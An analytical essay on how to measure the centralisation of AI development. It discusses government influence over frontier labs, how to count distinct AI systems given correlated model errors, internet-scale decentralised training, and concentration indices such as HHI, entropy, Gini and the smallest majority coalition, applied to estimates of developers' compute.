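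The arrangements that followed are harder to classify. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

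A framework is voluntary if a developer has released a model over officials' objections and suffered no consequences. If officials have objected several times and no developer has ever gone ahead, the framework works as a licence, whatever it is called. Outsiders cannot check this while the framework and the objections stay secret.

A state can go further and compel companies to work for it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence. The act also covers the distribution of essential supplies. By claiming most of the available compute, the government could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project while the companies remained privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that lawyers dispute whether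 this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Nationalisation is the easiest sign of state control to observe, because ownership changes hands publicly, but it isn't conclusive. States own many universities without choosing their experiments. To count a state and its laboratories as one actor, an analyst still needs evidence that officials decide which models the laboratories train.

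### A request to pause

In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dated the request to weeks earlier. It would have confined further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every laboratory had agreed. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA had pushed back on these reports, so the request itself is in dispute.

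If the NSA did make the request, that suggests the companies had the decision, at least formally, because an agency that ran the research would have told its staff to stop. But a request can work as an order if refusing it has serious consequences. Anthropic had learned in June how quickly the government could force it to withdraw a model, and OpenAI had seen this happen.

The companies' response would be better evidence of who decides than the request itself. If they paused because they agreed about the danger, the episode is weak evidence, since they might have paused anyway. If they paused against their own judgement, the government was deciding for them on this subject. If one of them carried on without penalty, it was making its own decision, but if it carried on until the government imposed a licence, the government made the final decision.

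The companies' public position fits none of these cases neatly. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses both had found in widely used cryptography. The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Companies under direct command would be unlikely to publish that argument. However, the statement doesn't make clear whether the research continued at full speed.

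The government's influence over disclosure looks stronger than its influence over research, though it still depended on the companies to tell it what they had found. VandeHei also claims that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. This matters more for counting actors than the request does, because a rejection is a decision with a result. If officials can veto releases at several companies, a count of who decides on releases should treat those companies as subject to one authority. VandeHei names none of the models, so the claim is hard to check. For decisions about what to train, the public evidence still supports counting OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government separately.

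### Inside the actor

Treating an organisation as one actor doesn't specify how it makes decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a single US government AGI project shows how many parties one project can contain. A board with legal authority from Congress could stop the project from training a new model. Technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A risk-monitoring team would be separate from the people who manage the risks. Each approach to safety research would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which approach will work.

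This project and one controlled by a single director would both count as one actor, but the director would need far fewer people's consent to do something reckless. Bostrom's singleton likewise counts as one actor whether it is a dictatorship or a democracy. Rival teams inside a project partly substitute for rival projects, since they can test different ideas and find each other's mistakes, but the leadership can end their competition by moving the compute to one team.

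Political scientists have a similar problem with states, which act as single actors internationally but divide power internally in very different ways. In *Decentralization: Conceptualization and Measurement* (2003), Aaron Schneider separates three dimensions. Fiscal decentralisation is how much of a country's public revenue and spending passes through regional and local governments. Administrative decentralisation is how much autonomy those governments have from central control, and one indicator is the share of their revenue that comes from their own taxes instead of central grants. Political decentralisation is how far they carry out political functions such as representation, and local elections are the obvious evidence of this. A country can score high on one dimension and low on another, for example if regions spend most of the budget but the central government appoints their governors.

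All three have a fair equivalent in AI. The fiscal question is what share of the compute and money a laboratory controls. The administrative question is whether it can choose its own research and pay for it from its own sales, or depends on what a parent allocates. The political question is who chooses its leaders. A single score for independence would hide how laboratories differ on these questions. Google DeepMind may have a great deal of scientific freedom, but Google allocates its compute and can replace its head. Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers, some of whom also finance it, but Google and Amazon can't appoint its chief executive.

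Dennis Rondinelli and others, studying administrative decentralisation in developing countries, distinguished deconcentration, in which a ministry moves its own staff to regional offices, from delegation to semi-autonomous bodies and devolution to governments with powers of their own. An AI company that opens a laboratory in another country has only deconcentrated, because the same managers still make the decisions. A parent company that lets a subsidiary run its own research has delegated, and can usually take the power back. Devolution would require something like a spin-off with its own board and chips.

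Tulia Falleti's work on Latin America shows that transferring responsibility does not always transfer power. In 1978, Argentina's military government handed primary schools to the provinces without the money to run them, which left the provinces more dependent on the central government. A laboratory that gains responsibility for a new model but must ask its parent company for every chip is in much the same position.

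The comparison is limited because a constitution usually specifies which government is the centre, while an AI developer can answer to a parent company for its budget, a cloud company for its chips and a security agency for its releases. Provinces also rarely leave their country, but a research team can resign and start a competitor, as the OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic did. A description of who depends on whom in AI may therefore be out of date within months, as Common Wealth's account of Microsoft and OpenAI now is.

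## Deciding what counts as one AI system

The number of actors doesn't determine the number of AI systems. One developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and dozens of companies can sell products that run on the same model.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much the number of AI systems can depend on what is counted. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and in September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the company launched the first ones. An agent is a running copy of a model with a task, some tools and a record of its own work. The effort therefore involved about 10,000 systems if we count agents, at least three if we count sets of weights, and one if we count developers. The sets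 of weights included an internal model, a further-trained version that OpenAI swapped in during the effort, and GPT-6 Astra, which put the finished proof into a form that a computer could check.

The number of agents is a good guide to how much work a developer can do at once, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many independent systems exist, so 10,000 is the wrong count for questions about centralisation. OpenAI moved agents to this problem from others, replaced their weights partway through, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the rest. It asked some groups to show that the equations are always well behaved and others to show that they aren't, but copies with opposite instructions still share any flaw that training left in the weights.

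Product names can inflate the count too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers that different models gave to the same questions. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87 per cent, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. This doesn't prove a common origin, but counting the Google and Writer models as two systems because they have different brand names would probably be overcounting.

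### Machines, controllers and objects

In 2017 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, distinguished three senses of decentralisation in an essay that appears in FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Architectural decentralisation is about how many physical computers a system has, and how many could break down without stopping it. Political decentralisation is about how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. Logical decentralisation is about whether the system behaves like one object or a swarm. Buterin's test for it is to imagine cutting the system in half, users included, and ask whether both halves would keep working as independent units. The English language would, so it is logically decentralised. A blockchain has many computers and many controllers, but Buterin classes it as logically centralised because everyone has to agree on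 one shared record.

a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization* replies that only the political sense deserves the word, and that engineers already have better terms, such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant", for the architectural one. That suits most AI policy debates, which are about who decides. The other two senses are still useful for working out what one system is.

| Case | Machines | Controllers | One object or many |
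| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company trains a model across several data centres | Many sites | One | One model |
| Independent owners train a model over the internet | Many sites | Many owners, but usually one design team | One model |
| Users run an open-weight model and its derivatives | Many sites | Many | Many separate copies with one origin |

Companies may spread a training run across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Such a run would survive a power cut at one site, but like the GPT-4.5 run, it would be controlled by one party and produce one model. If the network split in half and each half held a full copy of the weights, both halves could continue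 training, but they would gradually become two different models.

Copies of a finished model don't need to stay synchronised. If half the users of an open-weight model vanished, the other half could carry on using their copies. By Buterin's test, the family of copies is therefore a swarm. It is also politically decentralised, since it can have thousands of independent controllers. But every copy comes from one training run, which the test doesn't detect. Buterin covers this problem separately under "common mode failure", with the example that four jet engines are safer than one unless the same factory built the same fault into all four. A fault introduced in the training run could similarly be present in every copy of an open-weight model.

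### Training across separate owners

Training runs that pool chips from separate owners, as INTELLECT-1 did, have to work over slow internet connections. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections.

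Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, got round this by having the machines talk much less often. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Each of k workers receives a copy of the current weights, θ, and its own portion of the training data. A worker can be a whole cluster of chips.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps, usually 500 in their experiments, and ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
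3. Each worker calculates how far its copy has moved, θ − θᵢ, and sends only that.
4. The system averages these differences: Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights, taking earlier updates into account, and sends the result to every worker.

With eight workers and a small model of 150 million parameters, the method cut communication 500-fold. The resulting model also predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same time, compute and data (a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30, where lower is better). The method seems to be less efficient at larger scale. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation suggests 10,000 workers would need about six times as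 much compute as a centralised run.

Several groups have now trained models over the internet with DiLoCo or related methods.

| Run | Parameters | Training data (tokens) | Computing operations | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes at once |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total, about 17 per round |
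| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer chips |

The operation counts for the two 2026 runs use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its run as the largest of its kind, and the resulting model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet runs of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's compute is in the same range as those runs, and frontier compute has grown since. Compute for internet training has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts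 that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

The number of parties that controlled Covenant-72B depends on which kind of control is meant. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without permission, though almost no household has that many. A validator program scored contributions, partly by how much each one reduced the model's errors on sample data, and chose up to 20 per round. The developers picked the design and the training text, and they lowered a learning rate late in the run when progress stalled. Contributors could leave, and enough departures would have halted the run, but they had no say in what it trained. *Agora* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the Pluralis-8B run, reporting that no single entity owned or orchestrated the cluster, though a small set of operator nodes took part. In both runs, chip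 ownership was much more dispersed than authority over the design, and everyone's work went into one model.

### Many specialists or one general model

Some researchers expect the most capable AI to be a large collection of systems. Eric Drexler proposed this in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services. According to the summary in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a service delivers a specialised result for some task, given resources and time. Creating a new service is itself a task, so services can take over AI research too. Together, the services could then do nearly everything people do without anyone building a single superintelligent agent.

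Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call a similar outcome "patchwork AGI". Their example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent plans the work, and others search for news and company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. They argue that frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply. General intelligence might then emerge with no single system for a safety team to test. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none could solve alone. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi points out that it is unclear who is liable if individually harmless agents cause damage together.

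Hamish Low's 2025 essay *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* is more about companies than systems. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one laboratory pulls ahead by using its own AI for research. Low argues that a leading laboratory would still answer to its investors and compute suppliers. It would also need other firms to adapt its models to particular businesses, and serving them would take up chips that it might have used for research. The revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding of Anthropic are a constraint of this kind. Low concedes that these constraints increasingly break down once superintelligence exists. But even with them in place, an ecosystem of hundreds of firms could have only one AI system, if they all built their products on the same model.

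The opposing case rests on how cheap it is to copy a model. A developer pays for training once, and each further copy costs only the computing needed to run it. A general model can be switched to a different task with new instructions, whereas a specialised model may need its own training and can be obsolete when the next general model is released. Any improvement to the general model can reach every copy at once. Tomašev and colleagues accept part of this, noting that copies of one base model can communicate very quickly and are less likely to be misaligned with one another.

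Running the copies is expensive, however. OpenAI's agents generated about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes, which would cost far too much for a routine task such as sorting invoices. Specialised models therefore have a good chance of winning routine work, where a small saving recurs millions of times. For the hardest problems, including AI research, the general model now looks stronger. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues supported the patchwork hypothesis partly with evidence that most models could only manage software tasks of under three hours. Within a year, copies of one general model had settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. A commenter on Low's essay had predicted that superintelligence would come from "research swarms" of AIs, perhaps inside one large technology company. OpenAI's effort looked much like that, since it needed thousands of agents but no ecosystem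 of firms or specialised models.

Finding out where the specialised models come from could settle much of the disagreement. If most of them are fine-tuned versions of two or three general models, a thriving market of specialised products could be built on very few independent systems.

### Units that can be counted

The simplest unit is the independently trained base model, meaning one whose developer started from random weights instead of somebody else's. Fine-tuned versions, compressed versions and running agents don't count separately, and Covenant-72B counts once however many people contributed to it. A model that starts from random weights but learns from another model's outputs is harder to classify. It is independent if the worry is that the other developer might withdraw its weights, but much less so if the worry is that it inherited the other model's mistakes. An analyst can report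 the count with and without such models.

For many purposes, it is better to measure each base-model family's share of use than to count base models, because a count treats a model that nobody uses as equal to one that runs half the world's software. A family's share is the combined share of every product built on the same base model. Suppose ten coding assistants each handle a tenth of all requests, with seven built on one family and three on another. The larger family has 70 per cent of use, although no single product has more than 10 per cent. If a flaw in that family's base model survived fine-tuning, it could affect the assistants that handle 70 per cent of requests.

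Models from different families can still fail together, because their developers use similar data and methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. He recorded which items each model got wrong, calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of models, and put the average, φ, into a formula from survey statistics:

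effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and as one vote if they always err together (φ = 1). The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation the number of effective votes cannot exceed about 2.6.

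Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families (about 0.44) than across them (0.39 on average). The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60, even though they would be considered fully independent in a count of base models.

People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed correct answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8. A bigger limitation is that every task was a choice between two or three options, so the figure may not apply to open-ended work. The models are also no longer the newest, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so there is little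 reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

Low correlation isn't enough to make two models a good check on each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it rose slightly. This share depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, as well as on the correlation, ρ:

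both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false claims are accepted by both models. Replacing one with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the other's reduces this to 8.2 per cent. If the replacement instead accepts 25 per cent of false claims, at the same correlation of 0.26, the figure is 9.5 per cent and most of the benefit is lost.

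Correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often every model fails at once, which matters if society is relying on at least one of them to notice a problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this directly. All 17 models tested on a set of mathematics problems were wrong on the same 5.2 per cent of them, but at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. A correct model is of limited use if nobody knows which one it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

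All these figures describe mistakes on test questions. Two models could make different mistakes about Colombian law and still have acquired the same bad goal in training, or make similar mistakes and have acquired different goals. Shared ancestry is probably the better warning sign for a hidden goal or a deliberately planted flaw, while the measured correlation on the task in question is the better one for everyday misjudgements.

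## Turning shares into a number

Once an analyst has chosen a quantity, the units that hold it and a boundary, each unit's share is its amount divided by the total within the boundary. An index combines these shares into one number, which makes it easy to compare two dates or industries. But very different sets of shares can produce the same number, so it helps to calculate several indices from the same data and see where they lead to different conclusions.

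Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers were using in December 2025 make a convenient test case. They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same compute.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Percentage share, squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
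| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The calculation squares the unrounded shares. It leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest developers based in the United States.

### The number of actors and the top-k share

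The simplest index is the number of actors, n, which is 5. It gives SpaceXAI the same weight as OpenAI, and it depends on where the compiler of the list set the cutoff.

Much of the recent work on these indices comes from researchers who study blockchains, which have public records and are meant to run without a central authority. Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether a larger number of participants goes with a more even division among them. They found that it did not in blockchains like Bitcoin, whose participants compete with computing power to add entries. A rising number of AI developers is therefore weak evidence that development is becoming less centralised.

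The top-k share adds up the k largest shares:

top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here s₁ is the largest share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. The top-one share is 28.4 per cent and the top-three share is 73.7 per cent. Both are easy to explain, but the top-three share does not change when compute moves among the top three. Suppose OpenAI had 41.2 per cent, and DeepMind and Anthropic had only as much as Meta, 16.3 per cent each. The top-three share would still be 73.7 per cent, although OpenAI would have two and a half times as much compute as any competitor.

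### The HHI and the effective number

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) uses every share:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market with four firms, with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentages, which here is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The five developers have an HHI of 2,219, and a single developer with a 100 per cent share would have an HHI of 10,000. In the hypothetical case where OpenAI has 41.2 per cent, the HHI rises to about 2,590, reflecting a change that the top-three share does not.

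Squaring gives large holders extra weight. OpenAI has 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI but adds eight times as much to the index. The index is also the chance that two randomly picked units of the five developers' compute belong to the same developer, which is 22 per cent here. Squaring also has a theoretical basis. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026), which applies the same sum to voting power, credits Hall and Tideman with deriving the index in 1967 from a list of properties that a measure of market concentration should have.

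Few people have an intuition for 2,219, so the reciprocal is often more useful:

effective number = 10,000 / HHI

This is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same index. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman. For the five developers it is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5, which would mean equal shares.

The HHI combines two facts, which a little algebra separates:

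HHI = (10,000 / n) × (1 + V²)

V is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their average. Five equal developers would score 2,000, and the remaining 219 points come from the differences between them. So nearly all the concentration in this data set comes from the small number of developers rather than from one of them being ahead. Any five developers, even equal ones, would score above the 1,800 points at which US antitrust agencies start to call a market highly concentrated.

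The HHI doesn't measure how easily a newcomer could join. If the five had the same shares, the HHI would be 2,219 whether a startup could rent chips and catch up within a year or the five had bought every chip that factories can make for the next three years.

The indices in this section also don't capture growth when every developer grows at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If every developer's compute had grown at that rate, none of these indices would have changed, even though each developer could have done things by the end of 2025 that none could do two years earlier.

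### Entropy, for when small actors matter

Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, compared six ways of measuring decentralisation and preferred Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + … + sₙ log₂ sₙ)

H measures how hard it is to guess which actor holds a randomly chosen unit. It is zero if one actor holds everything and log₂ n if n actors hold equal shares. In those cases 2^H equals 1 and n, so it can serve as another effective number of actors. For the five developers, H is 2.24 and the effective number is 4.7, close to the 4.5 from the HHI.

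The HHI and entropy can give very different effective numbers when there are many small actors. Suppose one company has half of all compute and a thousand startups share the other half equally. The HHI is about 2,500, which gives an effective number of 4.0, while entropy gives about 63. Four is the better summary for someone worried about the company that has half, and 63 is better for someone who wants many groups trying different ideas.

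Ju and colleagues also object that the HHI shrinks towards zero in very decentralised systems, which makes such systems hard to compare. The HHI is 10 for a thousand equal actors and 5 for two thousand. Taking the reciprocal solves most of this problem because it gives effective numbers of 1,000 and 2,000. For a handful of frontier developers, the two measures work about equally well, and the HHI is much better known.

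### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient mainly to measure inequality of income and wealth. One way to compute it is to take the difference between every pair of actors, add these up, and divide by the number of actors times the total:

G = (sum of the differences between all pairs) / (n × total)

The five developers make ten pairs, whose differences add up to 5,686,000. Dividing by 5 × 6,127,000 gives 0.19. Zero means perfect equality, and the highest possible value with five actors is 0.8. The distribution is therefore fairly equal, but only because the calculation compares five very large developers with one another.

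Ju and colleagues show the problem with three cases. The Gini is zero whether one actor has everything, two have half each or four have a quarter each, while the HHI is 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 respectively. Using the Gini to measure centralisation would therefore mean rating a complete monopoly as perfectly decentralised.

The opposite error occurs when the list includes actors with almost nothing. In an example from Ovezik and colleagues, three holders with 3, 2 and 1 units have a Gini of 0.22, and adding a fourth holder with nothing raises it to 0.42. If Epoch AI's list had also included 95 startups with negligible compute, the Gini would have been 0.96 instead of 0.19. The HHI would have stayed at 2,219, because it sums the squares of the shares and the startups' squared shares would have been close to zero.

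A cutoff can keep tiny holders out, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice can affect the result. Srinivasan and Lee found in *Quantifying Decentralization* that the Gini for Bitcoin ownership was above 0.99 if they counted everyone on Earth, so they counted only accounts worth more than about $500,000. Ovezik and colleagues calculated Bitcoin's Gini over time for the 1,000 largest holders and again for all holders. The correlation between the two series was −0.93, so when ownership was becoming more equal by one count, it was usually becoming less equal by the other.

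### The smallest majority coalition

Srinivasan and Lee proposed a different index, partly because a Gini coefficient doesn't show how many people an attacker would have to compromise. They imagine a system with 1,000 currency exchanges, whose Gini is 0.8, and ten "miners", who add entries to the blockchain, whose Gini is 0.7. An attacker might need 57 exchanges to reach a majority but only three miners, so the miners are the weak point even though the Gini coefficients make the exchanges look more centralised.

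Their index is the smallest number of actors who together have a majority. They named it the Nakamoto coefficient after Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, and outside blockchains "smallest majority coalition" is a plainer name:

smallest majority coalition = the lowest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > 0.5

For the five developers, the smallest number that together hold more than half is 2, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 54.3 per cent between them. Srinivasan and Lee, among others, set the threshold at 51 per cent instead, which gives the same result here.

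The index is a whole number, so it can stay the same even when shares change a lot. It would be 2 whether the top two had 51 or 99 per cent between them, provided neither had a majority alone. It also doesn't show whether the members of the coalition would cooperate, and OpenAI and Google are fierce competitors.

A larger difficulty is that a majority of compute has no special significance in AI development, because no rule lets whoever has 51 per cent of the chips overrule the rest. A majority does matter in Bitcoin, where miners with most of the computing power can undo earlier transactions. Even there, Harding objects in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure* that a large minority can sometimes do the same if it is willing to bear the cost. He also complains that much of the data is easy to fake.

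An analyst can replace one half with any threshold that suits the question. The smallest coalition that reaches a quarter of the five developers' compute is OpenAI alone, and the smallest that reaches two thirds has three developers. An agreement to limit training that had to cover 90 per cent would need all five, because the four largest have 89.96 per cent, though estimates like these are far too imprecise to establish that four would fall short. If the question is who could train a frontier model without help, the threshold is an amount of compute instead of a share, and each of the five may meet it.

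Srinivasan and Lee extend the index to whole systems by calculating it for each essential part and taking the lowest result. The result depends on which parts are counted as essential. They point out that Bitcoin's coefficient would be 1 if one of the parts were "countries with substantial mining capacity", because most of the mining was in China at the time.

### Merging actors

That China example works because treating many miners as one country can only make them look more concentrated. For the HHI, the proof takes two lines. If two actors with shares a and b merge, their combined contribution changes from a² + b² to (a + b)², and

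(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

2ab ≥ 0, because shares are never negative, so (a + b)² ≥ a² + b².

When two actors with shares a and b merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by 2ab, or 20,000ab on the 10,000-point scale. *A Unified Theory of Ownership Concentration, Overlap, and Dependence* (2026) gives the same result for investors who merge their holdings. The increase is largest when both actors are large. Merging Google and Anthropic adds about 1,000 points, while merging Meta and SpaceXAI adds about 330.

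The earlier discussion of investment and supply ties gave increasingly loose definitions of an actor. The table puts numbers on these definitions by applying the ties, as they stood in late 2026, to the compute of December 2025.

| What makes developers one actor | Actors | HHI | Effective number | Gini | Smallest majority coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same corporate group | 5 | 2,219 | 4.5 | 0.19 | 2 |
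| A direct stake of at least 10% | 4 | 3,223 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Any shared corporate investor | 3 | 5,798 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Any supply tie as well | 2 | 7,277 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 1 |
| The same government | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The HHI more than quadruples from the first row to the last, even though no chips change hands. The Gini rises, then falls to zero. It would fall at the first step, from 0.19 to 0.07, if Meta and SpaceXAI merged and nothing else changed, because the new company would be about as large as the others. Ovezik and colleagues note the same difference in blockchain data, where combining accounts that belong to one owner raises the HHI but doesn't necessarily raise the Gini.

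The index by country in the last row had to be 10,000 because the data cover only American developers, so it isn't evidence of how AI development is divided among governments. If the data also included Chinese developers, and they had a tenth of the combined total, the index would be 8,200.

The gap between the organisation and country levels is still large in data that cover more countries. Akimitsu calculates an HHI that stays near 500 for the organisations that produce frontier models. Grouping the same organisations by country gives an HHI of more than 5,000 in 2026, though that figure is based on only 23 models from part of the year.

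### Changing the boundary

Most of the world's AI compute may not belong in the five developers' total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of these were probably running, depending on how long installation takes.

If the five hold a fraction f of the world's compute, each share shrinks by a factor of f and each square by f². When many small users have the rest, their squares are negligible, so

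world HHI ≈ f² × 2,219

If the five developers hold 40 per cent of the world's compute (f = 0.4), the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 355, equivalent to about 28 equal actors. OpenAI's share falls from 28 per cent of the five developers' compute to 11 per cent of the world's. Dividing the five developers' total by each estimate of the world's compute gives a range of values for f.

| World total (H100-equivalents) | f | World HHI, if the rest is widely spread |
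| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million sold | 0.31 | about 210 |
| 16 million running | 0.38 | about 330 |
| 12 million running | 0.51 | about 580 |

The condition about the rest matters a great deal, because if one unknown organisation had the other 60 per cent, the HHI at f = 0.4 would be 355 + 3,600 = 3,955. Akimitsu leaves the unlisted remainder out of the squares but keeps it in the total, and describes the result as a lower bound. There is also an upper bound if no holder in the remainder has a share above m, because the remainder then adds at most 10,000 × (1 − f) × m. Suppose nobody outside the five used more compute than SpaceXAI, which has 4 per cent of the world total at f = 0.4. The remainder then adds at most about 240 points, and the world HHI lies between 355 and about 600.

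That assumption is plausible for other AI developers but less so for other users. Google and Meta use some of the remainder to recommend videos and advertisements, and counting each parent company as one actor would raise the index.

The Gini and the smallest majority coalition are harder to extend to the whole world. Five developers with 40 per cent between them don't have a majority, so the coalition must have more than five members unless another user has a very large share. Calculating its size requires a list of the other users and their shares. The Gini requires the same list, including the users who have almost nothing.

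Because f is squared, the world index can change quickly even if the five keep the same sizes relative to one another. If f doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the world HHI would quadruple to about 1,420, while the HHI for the five alone would stay at 2,219. Epoch AI found signs that f is rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and if the two leading developers kept growing that much faster than the world, their share of the world's compute would double in about two and a half years.

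### How much the estimates' errors matter

The medians are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose share of Google's chips isn't public. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for DeepMind runs from 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 H100-equivalents.

At the top of that interval, with the other four at their medians, DeepMind has 36 per cent and is clearly the largest. The HHI rises to about 2,450 and the effective number falls to 4.1. However, the HHI can stay the same when the ranking changes. At the bottom of the interval, DeepMind drops to third place, but the HHI is 2,219, the same as before, because DeepMind's smaller share lowers the index by as much as the others' larger shares raise it.

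Epoch AI's accounting choices affect the HHI by a similar amount. Counting the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models (25 per cent of OpenAI's own compute, at the high estimate) would raise the HHI to about 2,330.

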